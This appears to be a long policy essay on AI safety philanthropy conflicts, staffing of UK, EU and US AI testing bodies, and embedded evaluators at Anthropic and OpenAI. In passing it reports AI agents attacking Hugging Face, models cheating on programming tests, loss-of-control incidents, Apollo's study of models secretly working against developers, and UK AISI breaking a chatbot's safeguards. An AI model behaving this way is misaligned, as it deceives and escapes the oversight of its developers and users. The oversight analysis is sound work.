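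Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. It thought powerful AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that worked only on safety. Being close to OpenAI would also help Open Philanthropy learn about AI research and react to events it couldn't predict.

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also said its technical advisers had largely persuaded it that OpenAI was one of the two most suitable companies to partner with, but it didn't say whether those advisers included the two who worked there. It also consulted other safety organisations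 and AI companies, but didn't name them.

Critics objected at the time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, the real benefit to OpenAI was a respected funder's approval.

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board. The Amodeis left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial, according to Fortune (2025). Karnofsky left the board in 2021. He was already married to Daniela Amodei when he later joined Anthropic, where he works on its safety policy.

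Open Philanthropy was right about how important OpenAI would become, and $30 million now looks like a low price for a board seat there. Other backers had pledged far more money, so it would be unfair to blame the grant for OpenAI's later commercial success. Nor are Karnofsky's marriage and new job, years later, fair evidence of what he wanted in 2017. But Open Philanthropy had judged that OpenAI's leaders closely shared its values, and some of its closest contacts there left less than four years later over the company's direction. This suggests that close personal ties made it too confident about where OpenAI was heading, though many people without such ties were also surprised.

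The plan for checking the results was weak even by the standards of the time. Open Philanthropy asked whether the partnership would lead to "concrete differences" at OpenAI, but didn't say in advance which differences would count. Karnofsky was best placed to answer, but he would have been assessing his own work on the board, and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy reported to him. It is still unclear from the public record what he changed at OpenAI.

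### Can rival donors correct each other?

Funders who work at AI companies have knowledge that is hard to get in any other way. An engineer at Anthropic who donates her shares may know which safety problems her colleagues can't solve, and which published methods nobody at the company uses. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and sharp critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be enthusiastic about Anthropic's staff giving to improve their own industry, because they know it so well.

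Several large donors could also notice projects that any one of them would miss. If each of three funders overlooks 30% of good projects and their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook only about 3% of them (0.3³). If they all overlook the same projects, the figure stays at 30%. But independence also makes harmful projects more likely to be funded, because a project needs only one funder to approve it. If each of the three independently approves 10% of harmful projects, at least one will approve about 27% of them.

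The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff have no obvious financial reason to protect each other's companies, so each could fund criticism of the other's. But both could lose from rules that slow the whole industry. The donors may also be less independent of each other than they look. According to The Next Web (2026), Berger said that Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation compare notes, and that the foundation had hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on AI and disease. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and names it as one of two main channels for the new money. If Anthropic's staff let Coefficient choose their grants, AI safety will have many more donors but hardly any more independent judgement. Berger says there is plenty of room for other organisations and doesn't expect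 Coefficient to become overwhelmingly dominant.

### Which remedies are worth using?

Recusal, where someone with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision, is easy when only one employee has the conflict. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife works at MATS, a Coefficient grantee. A colleague could decide on MATS's grants. The person with the conflict should still take part in the discussion, because they often know the work best. Recusal is much harder when the person with the conflict is the head of the organisation, as in 2017, or the donor. A donor whose conflict comes from owning shares can sell them or give the final decision to someone who owns none.

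Disclosure lets outsiders ask better questions. Nearly everything critics know about the personal ties behind the 2017 grant comes from Open Philanthropy's own announcement. But disclosing the ties left the decision with the same people, and disclosures go out of date. Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI in 2018, which made Karnofsky's conflict considerably more serious than the one disclosed a year earlier.

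Feedback is hard to keep anonymous in a small field. If a funder supports only four groups that study a topic, a detailed complaint will probably reveal who wrote it. An outside organisation could collect the answers, combine them across many grantees and also ask people who have left the field. The results might show the funder that its grantees are afraid of it, but they're unlikely to show that one group's main method has failed.

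There is better evidence for long grants with few conditions, although it concerns research results, not honesty. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. During the period they studied, the institute funded people instead of specific projects, usually for five years at a time, and tolerated early failure. Its scientists produced many more highly cited papers, but also more flops. The institute picks exceptional people, so the comparison may not have removed every difference between the groups. An AI safety group with five years of guaranteed money would also have less to lose by admitting in its second year that a method had failed, though the fear of losing funding would return as renewal approached.

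Independent advisers would probably have helped most in 2017. Open Philanthropy could have asked someone with no ties to OpenAI to write the case against the grant, list the changes that would count as success, and check three years later whether they had happened. Such a person might have been hard to find when the field was so small. Finding one should be easier now, but an adviser whose organisation gets most of its money from the same funder has the same reason to keep quiet as any other grantee.

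## Can governments hire and keep people who understand frontier AI?

Government offices that test or regulate AI compete for staff with the companies they oversee, and increasingly with charities. UK AISI, for example, lost its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, to Resolution, which is funded by Coefficient. Britain has nevertheless built a large team that knows frontier AI well. The EU's team has grown slowly, and the American one is probably the smallest of the three. There seem to be no public figures on how long people stay at any of them.

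### Staff, money and pay

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 140 (June 2026) | No public figure |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (June 2026) | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit (June 2026), plus an unknown number elsewhere | No public figure |
| Budget | £66 million a year | €46.5 million (2025, period unclear) | $10 million a year, or $15 million with a loan (2026) |
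| Technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | Up to $195,200 on the normal federal scale (2025) |
| Contract | Permanent in at least one advert | One year at first, six at most (2026) | Federal jobs and temporary assignments |
| Time to hire | No public figure | Several months (2025) | No public figure |

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives the British staff total and the EU's budget and pay. The newer EU staff numbers come from a parliamentary answer by Henna Virkkunen, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. People still quote a figure of 125 for the EU office, but it dates from 2025. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts UK AISI at only "roughly 100 employees", probably because it counted just the technical staff.

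The size of the American centre is harder to establish. Transformer reported in the summer of 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the American centre. That could mean the American centre had up to about 80 people if the comparison covered all staff, or only about 30 if it covered just technical staff. The budget suggests the lower number. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million pays for 43 people and $10 million for 29, with nothing left for computing.

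Sources also disagree about how much smaller the centre's budget is than Britain's. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News says UK AISI has about eight times as much, while Transformer says almost six times. At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times the centre's regular $10 million and 5.9 times $15 million.

The extra $5 million is half of a $10 million payment from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. IFP spreads the payment over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September 2026, so Transformer's figure was reasonable in the summer and the Associated Press's was reasonable in November. IFP and Transformer call the money a loan, but a member of Congress called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute,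 upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (2024). If the centre has to repay it, the true long-run figure is nearer $10 million.

Both governments have talked about spending more. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for UK AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but didn't say over how many years. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for the American centre for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP estimates $84 million. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a larger version of the centre, gives a range of $67 million to $155 million. All three estimates come from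 people who want the centre to grow, and the width of FAS's range suggests that nobody knows precisely what good testing costs.

A bigger budget doesn't help an office that can't recruit. Britain's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. Its department mainly blamed slow recruitment, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025). The incubator was in the same department as UK AISI at the time, so money and being part of the British government don't by themselves explain UK AISI's success at hiring.

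### How UK AISI recruited

Pay probably helped, but it explains less than one might expect. UK AISI pays at most £145,000, or about $195,000, which is almost exactly the top of the normal American federal scale. Technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The British salary is more competitive in London, where engineers generally earn less than in the United States, and it is far above what the civil service would normally offer. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an advert for a job at the institute, lists a base salary of £68,770 at the highest level, plus a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230, more than half of the total. The allowance lets the institute pay engineers more without changing the pay of every other official at the same grade.

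The institute's first recruits made it easier to attract others. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched in June 2023 and which initially had 14 researchers. Petropoulos and Reddel write in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that within three months of its founding the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at frontier laboratories. Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Young researchers who joined could expect to learn from them. The institute had 60 researchers by the end of 2024, according to ZDNet Korea (2025), and about 90 technical staff by August 2025.

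UK AISI could also offer work that a university couldn't. The institute says its staff get priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing and test leading models before release. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards. He could join because the institute hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

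The institute has had political backing from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak how fast AI was advancing. Leung later advised Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, on AI while working at the institute, and in September 2026 she became its vice-chair and an adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). This backing may help with hiring, since researchers who take a large pay cut presumably want someone to act on their findings. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, says its founders also deliberately freed it from much of Whitehall's bureaucracy.

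These advantages all arrived together, so it's impossible to say which mattered most. A government that copied only the allowance might be disappointed.

On his first day in office in July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed UK AISI, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. The move may help the institute, because the Cabinet Office is closer to the prime minister. But its staff had to deal with a new department in the same summer that AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

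### Do they stay?

Some of the people who have joined or left are publicly known, but turnover rates are not. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member of UK AISI, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving left in 2026. By late November, two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had replaced the institute's interim director from GCHQ. These are all prominent people, and their departures don't show how many ordinary testers leave.

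Some staff told The New York Times they saw the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests they never planned to stay for a whole career. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, used the same phrase in July to describe the hiring he wants at CAISI. But one repost of the British AI Security Institute's advert for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* lists the contract as permanent, so at least some staff there can stay.

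Growth in headcount doesn't show how well a government institute keeps its staff. Between August 2025 and June 2026, UK AISI's technical staff rose from about 90 to just over 100. If 15% left each year, about 11 would have left in those ten months, and the institute would have needed about 21 recruits to grow by ten. If 40% left each year, it would have lost 30 and needed 40 recruits, so a large part of the team would be new despite the same growth.

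Each institute could easily publish its turnover rate and the median length of service of its technical staff without helping an attacker. Until they do, outsiders could follow the careers of people named on the institutes' research papers. Transformer used LinkedIn to find at least two people who moved from the EU AI Office to UK AISI in 2025. This method would miss staff from the intelligence services, who tend not to disclose where they work.

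### Why hiring is slow in Brussels

To apply to the EU's AI Office in the summer of 2026, candidates had to be EU citizens and know two EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). They had to fill in a form for the office and register separately in an EU-wide database. If their profile matches a vacancy, the office may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test, an interview or both. The call closed on 8 September 2026 and was for roughly 40 jobs spread over 2027, so successful applicants will wait nearly four months and possibly more than a year. The Commission can cancel or postpone the jobs because it hasn't yet secured the money for them.

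Good candidates often have other offers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, told Transformer that some took other jobs while waiting for the EU office to decide.

Successful applicants start with a one-year contract, which the office can extend to six years in total. Six years is long enough to learn how several developers behave, and longer than most programme managers stay at DARPA. The short first contract is probably a bigger obstacle than the six-year limit, since few people with a secure job in London or Paris will want to move to Brussels for a post that may end after a year.

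Rigid salary scales make it hard to pay more for rare skills. But EU staff pay little tax, so their salaries are worth more than they look beside the British ones.

Nationality further limits whom the EU can hire. EU rules let its institutions hire people from outside the EU in some circumstances, but doing so can provoke political opposition. In 2023 the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after President Macron of France and others objected. The institutions also face informal pressure to balance their staff among the EU's 27 nationalities.

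The most visible failure was in hiring the lead scientific adviser, who was supposed to guide the office's testing of general-purpose models. The Commission advertised the job in November and December 2024. It had received dozens of applications but appointed nobody by the following May, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The post was still empty in September 2025, after the first rules on these models had taken effect, as was that of head of the safety unit. It's unclear when, or whether, the Commission filled them. Petropoulos and Reddel had warned in 2024 that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser.

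Even so, the office had more than 140 staff by June 2026, up from about 100 a year earlier. It had planned to reach 140 by the end of 2025 and then raised its target to about 160. Its safety unit has hired Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone needed 200 people.

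A regulator also needs different staff from a testing institute. The EU office has to write formal requests, keep evidence that will stand up in court and answer the company's lawyers, so the 2026 call is for legal officers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists. A smaller share of engineers isn't necessarily a weakness, as long as the lawyers can get technical questions answered quickly.

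The office can get some of those answers from a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, which the AI Act created. Members can send the office a formal alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and can ask the Commission to demand information from its developer. This gives the office access to scientists who would not apply for a one-year contract. But members have other jobs, and they must be independent of AI developers, which excludes people who currently work at frontier companies and have the most up-to-date knowledge. The panel can tell the office that a developer's explanation is implausible, but the office's own staff still have to read the logs.

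### Borrowing what you can't hire

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to a government office for a limited period. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* describes a scheme through which Canada hopes to bring 50 outside leaders into its public service. American agencies can borrow people from universities and some non-profits under a special law, and the American testing centre also takes guest researchers. A secondee can teach an office a new method within weeks, but when she leaves, she takes her knowledge of its unfinished cases with her and may return to an employer that would find it useful. IFP considers temporary assignments too piecemeal to staff even a minimal version of the American centre.

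Fellowships usually bring younger people into government, with an outside organisation paying their salaries. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit funded by Open Philanthropy, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that one donor was choosing who would advise lawmakers. Fellowships help people find out whether they like government work, and some stay. But fellows seldom have the experience to challenge a senior engineer at a developer, and an office that relies on them has to train a new group every year or two.

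Outside advisers are the cheapest and fastest option. They can warn an office about a problem early or criticise its test plans, but they know only what the office tells them, and officials may ignore their advice. The advice also depends on who sits on the panel. An earlier EU expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and it dropped proposed "red lines" on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens from its guidelines.

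Testing software can preserve some of an expert's knowledge after the expert leaves. UK AISI publishes Inspect, a free program for testing AI models. The tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them (including any tools the model may use) and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the model through the tasks and saves a log of every step. A new recruit can then read how a predecessor ran a test, and a colleague in Washington or Brussels can rerun it on another model, change one setting and see whether the result holds.

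Evaluators who use Inspect still need access to unreleased models, and they still have to decide which dangers are worth testing for and interpret the results. IFP notes that they must read through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it found a shortcut or failed because the question was faulty. If a shared test's scoring rule marks correct answers wrong, every institute that uses the test will get results that are wrong in the same way.

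IFP expects that evaluations could run for many years before they need major updates, which would free engineers for other work. That seems optimistic, because testers recently had to start watching for agents that cheat. Old tests are still useful for comparing this year's model with last year's, but an office that built no new ones would gradually stop noticing new dangers.

Written records can preserve what Inspect leaves out, such as what a developer promised in a meeting. The EU office seems to understand this, since one job in its 2026 call involves keeping track of each AI developer, following up on its answers and "flagging inconsistencies or missed deadlines". For each developer, a useful record would list what the office asked, what the company replied, which model version the answer concerned and what the company later changed. A new case officer could then notice when a reply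 contradicts one from two years earlier. The record would probably leave out what her predecessor thought of the company's staff, since officials rarely put such judgements in a file that lawyers might obtain.

Von Knebel warns that borrowing experts can make a regulator more dependent on outsiders if none of their expertise stays when they leave. An office could reduce this risk by asking every secondee to hand over a working test and its logs, and to make sure a colleague has run the test without help before the secondment ends.

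### Has better staffing produced better oversight?

UK AISI, the best-staffed body, also has the best visible record. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The New York Times, and broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both credited UK AISI, but not CAISI, in their mid-2026 documents.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because CAISI's score of zero could reflect its size and some bad luck. Transformer says only that the documents list "multiple" British findings. Suppose one document credits UK AISI with finding three flaws, and that CAISI has a third of the staff and is equally good per person. We would expect CAISI to find one flaw, but if discoveries come at random, it would find none about 37% of the time. With six British findings, the chance would still be about 14%.

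The counts also depend on access. A team that gets the final model for two weeks will find more than an equally skilled team that gets an early version for three days, and the documents don't always specify how long each body had. The EU AI Office could not require access to any model until August 2026, so we can't infer anything about its staff from the absence of credits for it in June.

Publication rules matter just as much. The developer decides what goes into its document, and may leave out a flaw that it hasn't fixed or that a government wants kept secret. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to UPI (2026), and most never became public. The White House then halted CAISI's reports in June. UK AISI also keeps much of its research private. The two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, so a document may credit only one of them for a flaw that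 both helped find. Anthropic chose to describe its work with both in 2025, and credited each with finding vulnerabilities.

A fairer comparison would give both teams the same version of a model for the same number of days, and have them record their findings before talking to each other. Counting the serious flaws that the developer then fixed would be more informative than counting the flaws found, because only fixing a flaw makes anyone safer.

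Banking provides some causal evidence that more attention from supervisors helps. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into districts, and the largest banks in each district get more of its supervisors' time. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention in a district with few big banks than it would in New York. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) used this difference in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* and found that banks with more attention made safer loans and suffered less in downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less.

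This finding supports hiring more overseers, but the study measured hours of attention, not how well the supervisors understood banking. More staff also can't make up for missing access. According to The New York Times, UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. More engineers would find more flaws in the finished models, but they still wouldn't know what happened during training.

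## Do inspectors placed inside companies learn more, and do they stay independent?

An evaluator who works inside an AI company can learn things that UK AISI's testers can't, including how the company trains its models. But she also shares an office with the people she is judging and needs their goodwill to learn much from them. Evidence from older kinds of inspection suggests that overseers who are close to a company supervise it better, but familiar inspectors report fewer problems than new ones. Even a well-informed team can fail if nobody acts on its findings in time.

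### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished products. He said they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI "will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

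Both companies also publicly endorsed the evaluators' freedom to publish. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in private negotiations on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to a rival. The negotiators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

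Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

### What exists so far

A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, meaning their internal design. Not seeing the architecture probably matters little for checking whether staff follow the safety rules, but it could matter for judging whether a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

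Anthropic's employees may tell the METR team anything else they would tell a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The company can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could presumably end it.

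The other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will see more than SecureBio does and won't need approval to publish.

It is too early to say what the METR team has learned. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. But it had reviewed earlier risk reports without employee-level access, so the new reviews aren't clear evidence that the access made a difference.

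OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The organisations will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more than most outsiders see, but each project is narrow.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
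|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A single training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff it can talk to |
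| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, and no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the company rewards good results. Alignment means that a model does what its developer intends.)

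The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they don't keep Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read Slack, where much of the company's daily conversation happens. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team.

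OpenAI describes this as a first phase, and the terms have improved in at least one way. In the summer pilot, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort on site and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from their public summary, according to CNA's report on the pilot. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. But its placement lasts four months and allows conversations only with selected employees, so it isn't embedded evaluation in the sense that either chief executive described.

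### What someone on the inside can learn

Jake Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing work at NIST in 2023. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he says the effort's mistake was "placement", because it had neither the money nor the access to put teams inside the companies. He compares AI testing to chip manufacturing, where testing only the finished silicon wafer can show that it is faulty, but measuring after every step also shows which step went wrong, often while there's still time to fix it.

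A test after training might show that an AI model cheats on programming tasks. An evaluator who was there during training might have seen the company reward the model for passing tests without checking how it passed them. She might even have read the training plan beforehand, when it would have been easy to change.

She would also see how the company makes decisions. Minutes of a meeting might record that the safety team agreed to a launch. An inspector who was in the room would know whether the team agreed willingly or gave up after several arguments, and could ask about it informally. Hayek thought this kind of local knowledge could never reach a central office as statistics.

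Inspectors learn more if the company's staff trust them. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects that if government security experts joined a company's safety team over pizza, the team would leave. People at organisations like METR already know the safety staff and can tell when they are joking.

Some causal evidence suggests that overseers do better when they are nearby. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, studied American banks whose federal regulator closed its local field office. The banks then paid out more cash, relied more on borrowed money and became more likely to fail. This suggests that local examiners had not mainly been protecting the banks. If they had been, moving supervision further away should have made the banks safer. The study can't fully separate the effect of losing local knowledge from that of less frequent contact, and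 it covers examiners based near banks, who are less close than inspectors placed inside a company.

Inspectors inside a company depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator have a good reason to say nothing. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

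A related problem is that Apollo's contract bars it from publishing what an OpenAI employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. This protects OpenAI from the publication of gossip, but it also lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing remark out of the report if no document backs it up. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm a remark. Informal remarks are therefore most useful as tips about which logs to read.

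The team's size is another limit. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents.

A rough calculation supports him. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack, which is 18 working days in total. Six people who each work 230 days a year have 1,380 working days, enough for about 77 such visits, with no time left for the weeks of analysis and writing that follow each one. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the company had 80 loss-of-control incidents. Six people can investigate the worst incidents properly, but they can't check everything, so it matters a great deal who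 decides what they look at.

### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. Each site now has at least two. They work there full-time, walk through the plant, attend meetings and read the operator's list of faults. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit to examine particular systems.

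Federal rules guarantee the inspectors' access, so it doesn't depend on the operator's goodwill. The plant must give them an office and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is very close to what Amodei promised. The rules also forbid plant staff from warning each other that an inspector is coming. The agency chooses the inspectors, and they report to it. They can't own shares in the companies they inspect or stay at one site for more than seven years.

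The seven-year limit on an inspector's posting at one plant is a compromise. A new inspector needs a long time to learn a reactor, and moving a family across the country every two years would drive good people out of the job. But an inspector who lives near the plant for seven years will probably have friends there, which could make it harder to stay independent.

The NRC had inspectors on site when it missed one of the most serious problems in its history. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water inside. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have noticed. Inspectors at the plant had known about signs of the leak but hadn't recognised how serious they were, partly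 because they hadn't had enough training on this kind of corrosion. The agency also asked fewer questions because it considered the plant a good performer.

The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse could go almost anywhere in the plant, but they needed a specialist to explain what they were seeing and a reason to doubt the plant's good reputation. Someone at an AI company could likewise see a strange result in the training logs every week until it seemed normal. The METR team would probably benefit from visits by specialists from outside Anthropic who aren't used to how it does things.

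### Do familiar inspectors report less?

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who replaced a colleague at a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited many times.

Jin and Lee attribute part of this gap to differences between inspectors. One may care most about fridge temperatures and another about hand-washing, and a restaurant can learn to satisfy whichever inspector it usually gets. They attribute the rest to a new inspector's fresh eyes. Both effects can occur without corruption or even a particularly friendly relationship between inspector and restaurant. Repairs between visits don't easily explain the gap, because in both cases the restaurant had already been inspected and had a chance to fix any problems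 found.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to AI companies. A restaurant inspector with a standard checklist can find a dirty fridge on her first day, but METR's researchers misunderstood a basic word in the Hugging Face messages until their third visit. A new evaluator at Anthropic would probably find less in her first few months than an experienced one would. Familiarity is more likely to become a problem later, once she has accepted the company's explanations for things a newcomer would question.

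Bank supervisors have described how quickly people can start to defer to a company. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He reported that staff often deferred to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen supervisors being captured by the banks within three weeks of starting the job. That is one person's impression, but if it's even roughly right, replacing inspectors every few years won't be enough to keep them independent.

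A team can help, because one member may raise a problem that another has got used to. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, studied federal inspections of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Agencies may send more people to platforms they already suspect, so the study looked for differences in team size unrelated to a platform's condition. Adding an inspector led to more severe penalties. An extra inspector gives the team more time to look around, and inspectors find it harder to overlook a violation as a favour when a colleague is watching. The METR team of six therefore has an advantage over the summer pilot at OpenAI, to which METR and Redwood sent one researcher each.

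Rotation works best if team members leave at different times. Suppose six evaluators each serve three years. If two leave every year, four will always have at least a year's experience at the company, and two will be new enough to ask obvious questions. If all six leave together, nobody on the team will have a full year's experience there for one year in every three.

Trade secrets make rotation harder for AI than for nuclear power. An NRC inspector can move from one company's reactor to another's and bring useful comparisons. But an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic knows how OpenAI trains its models, which is what the companies worried about in October. She could spend six months on public research before moving, since the most sensitive details go out of date quickly. Or she could return to METR's office and review her successors' work, which would keep her knowledge available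 without leaving her at the company.

Rotating people also doesn't change the incentives of the organisation they come from. If METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for its most important work, every new team member has the same reason to avoid offending the company. Leicht suggests rotating evaluators and building up more evaluation organisations, though he admits that they'd still have blind spots. He considers METR the closest thing to a complete embedded evaluator, with Apollo some way behind, so few organisations could take turns for now.

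### Who decides what they look at?

An inspector who chooses her own targets can use everything she has learned. But if she has grown fond of the company, she can also use that freedom to avoid looking where she might find problems. Choosing targets at random would prevent this, and an experiment in India tested how much less effective it would make inspections.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with Gujarat's environmental regulator to double the rate of inspections for a randomly chosen group of factories. They required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These visits improved compliance only slightly, and the regulator found fewer of the worst polluters through them than through the visits it chose itself.

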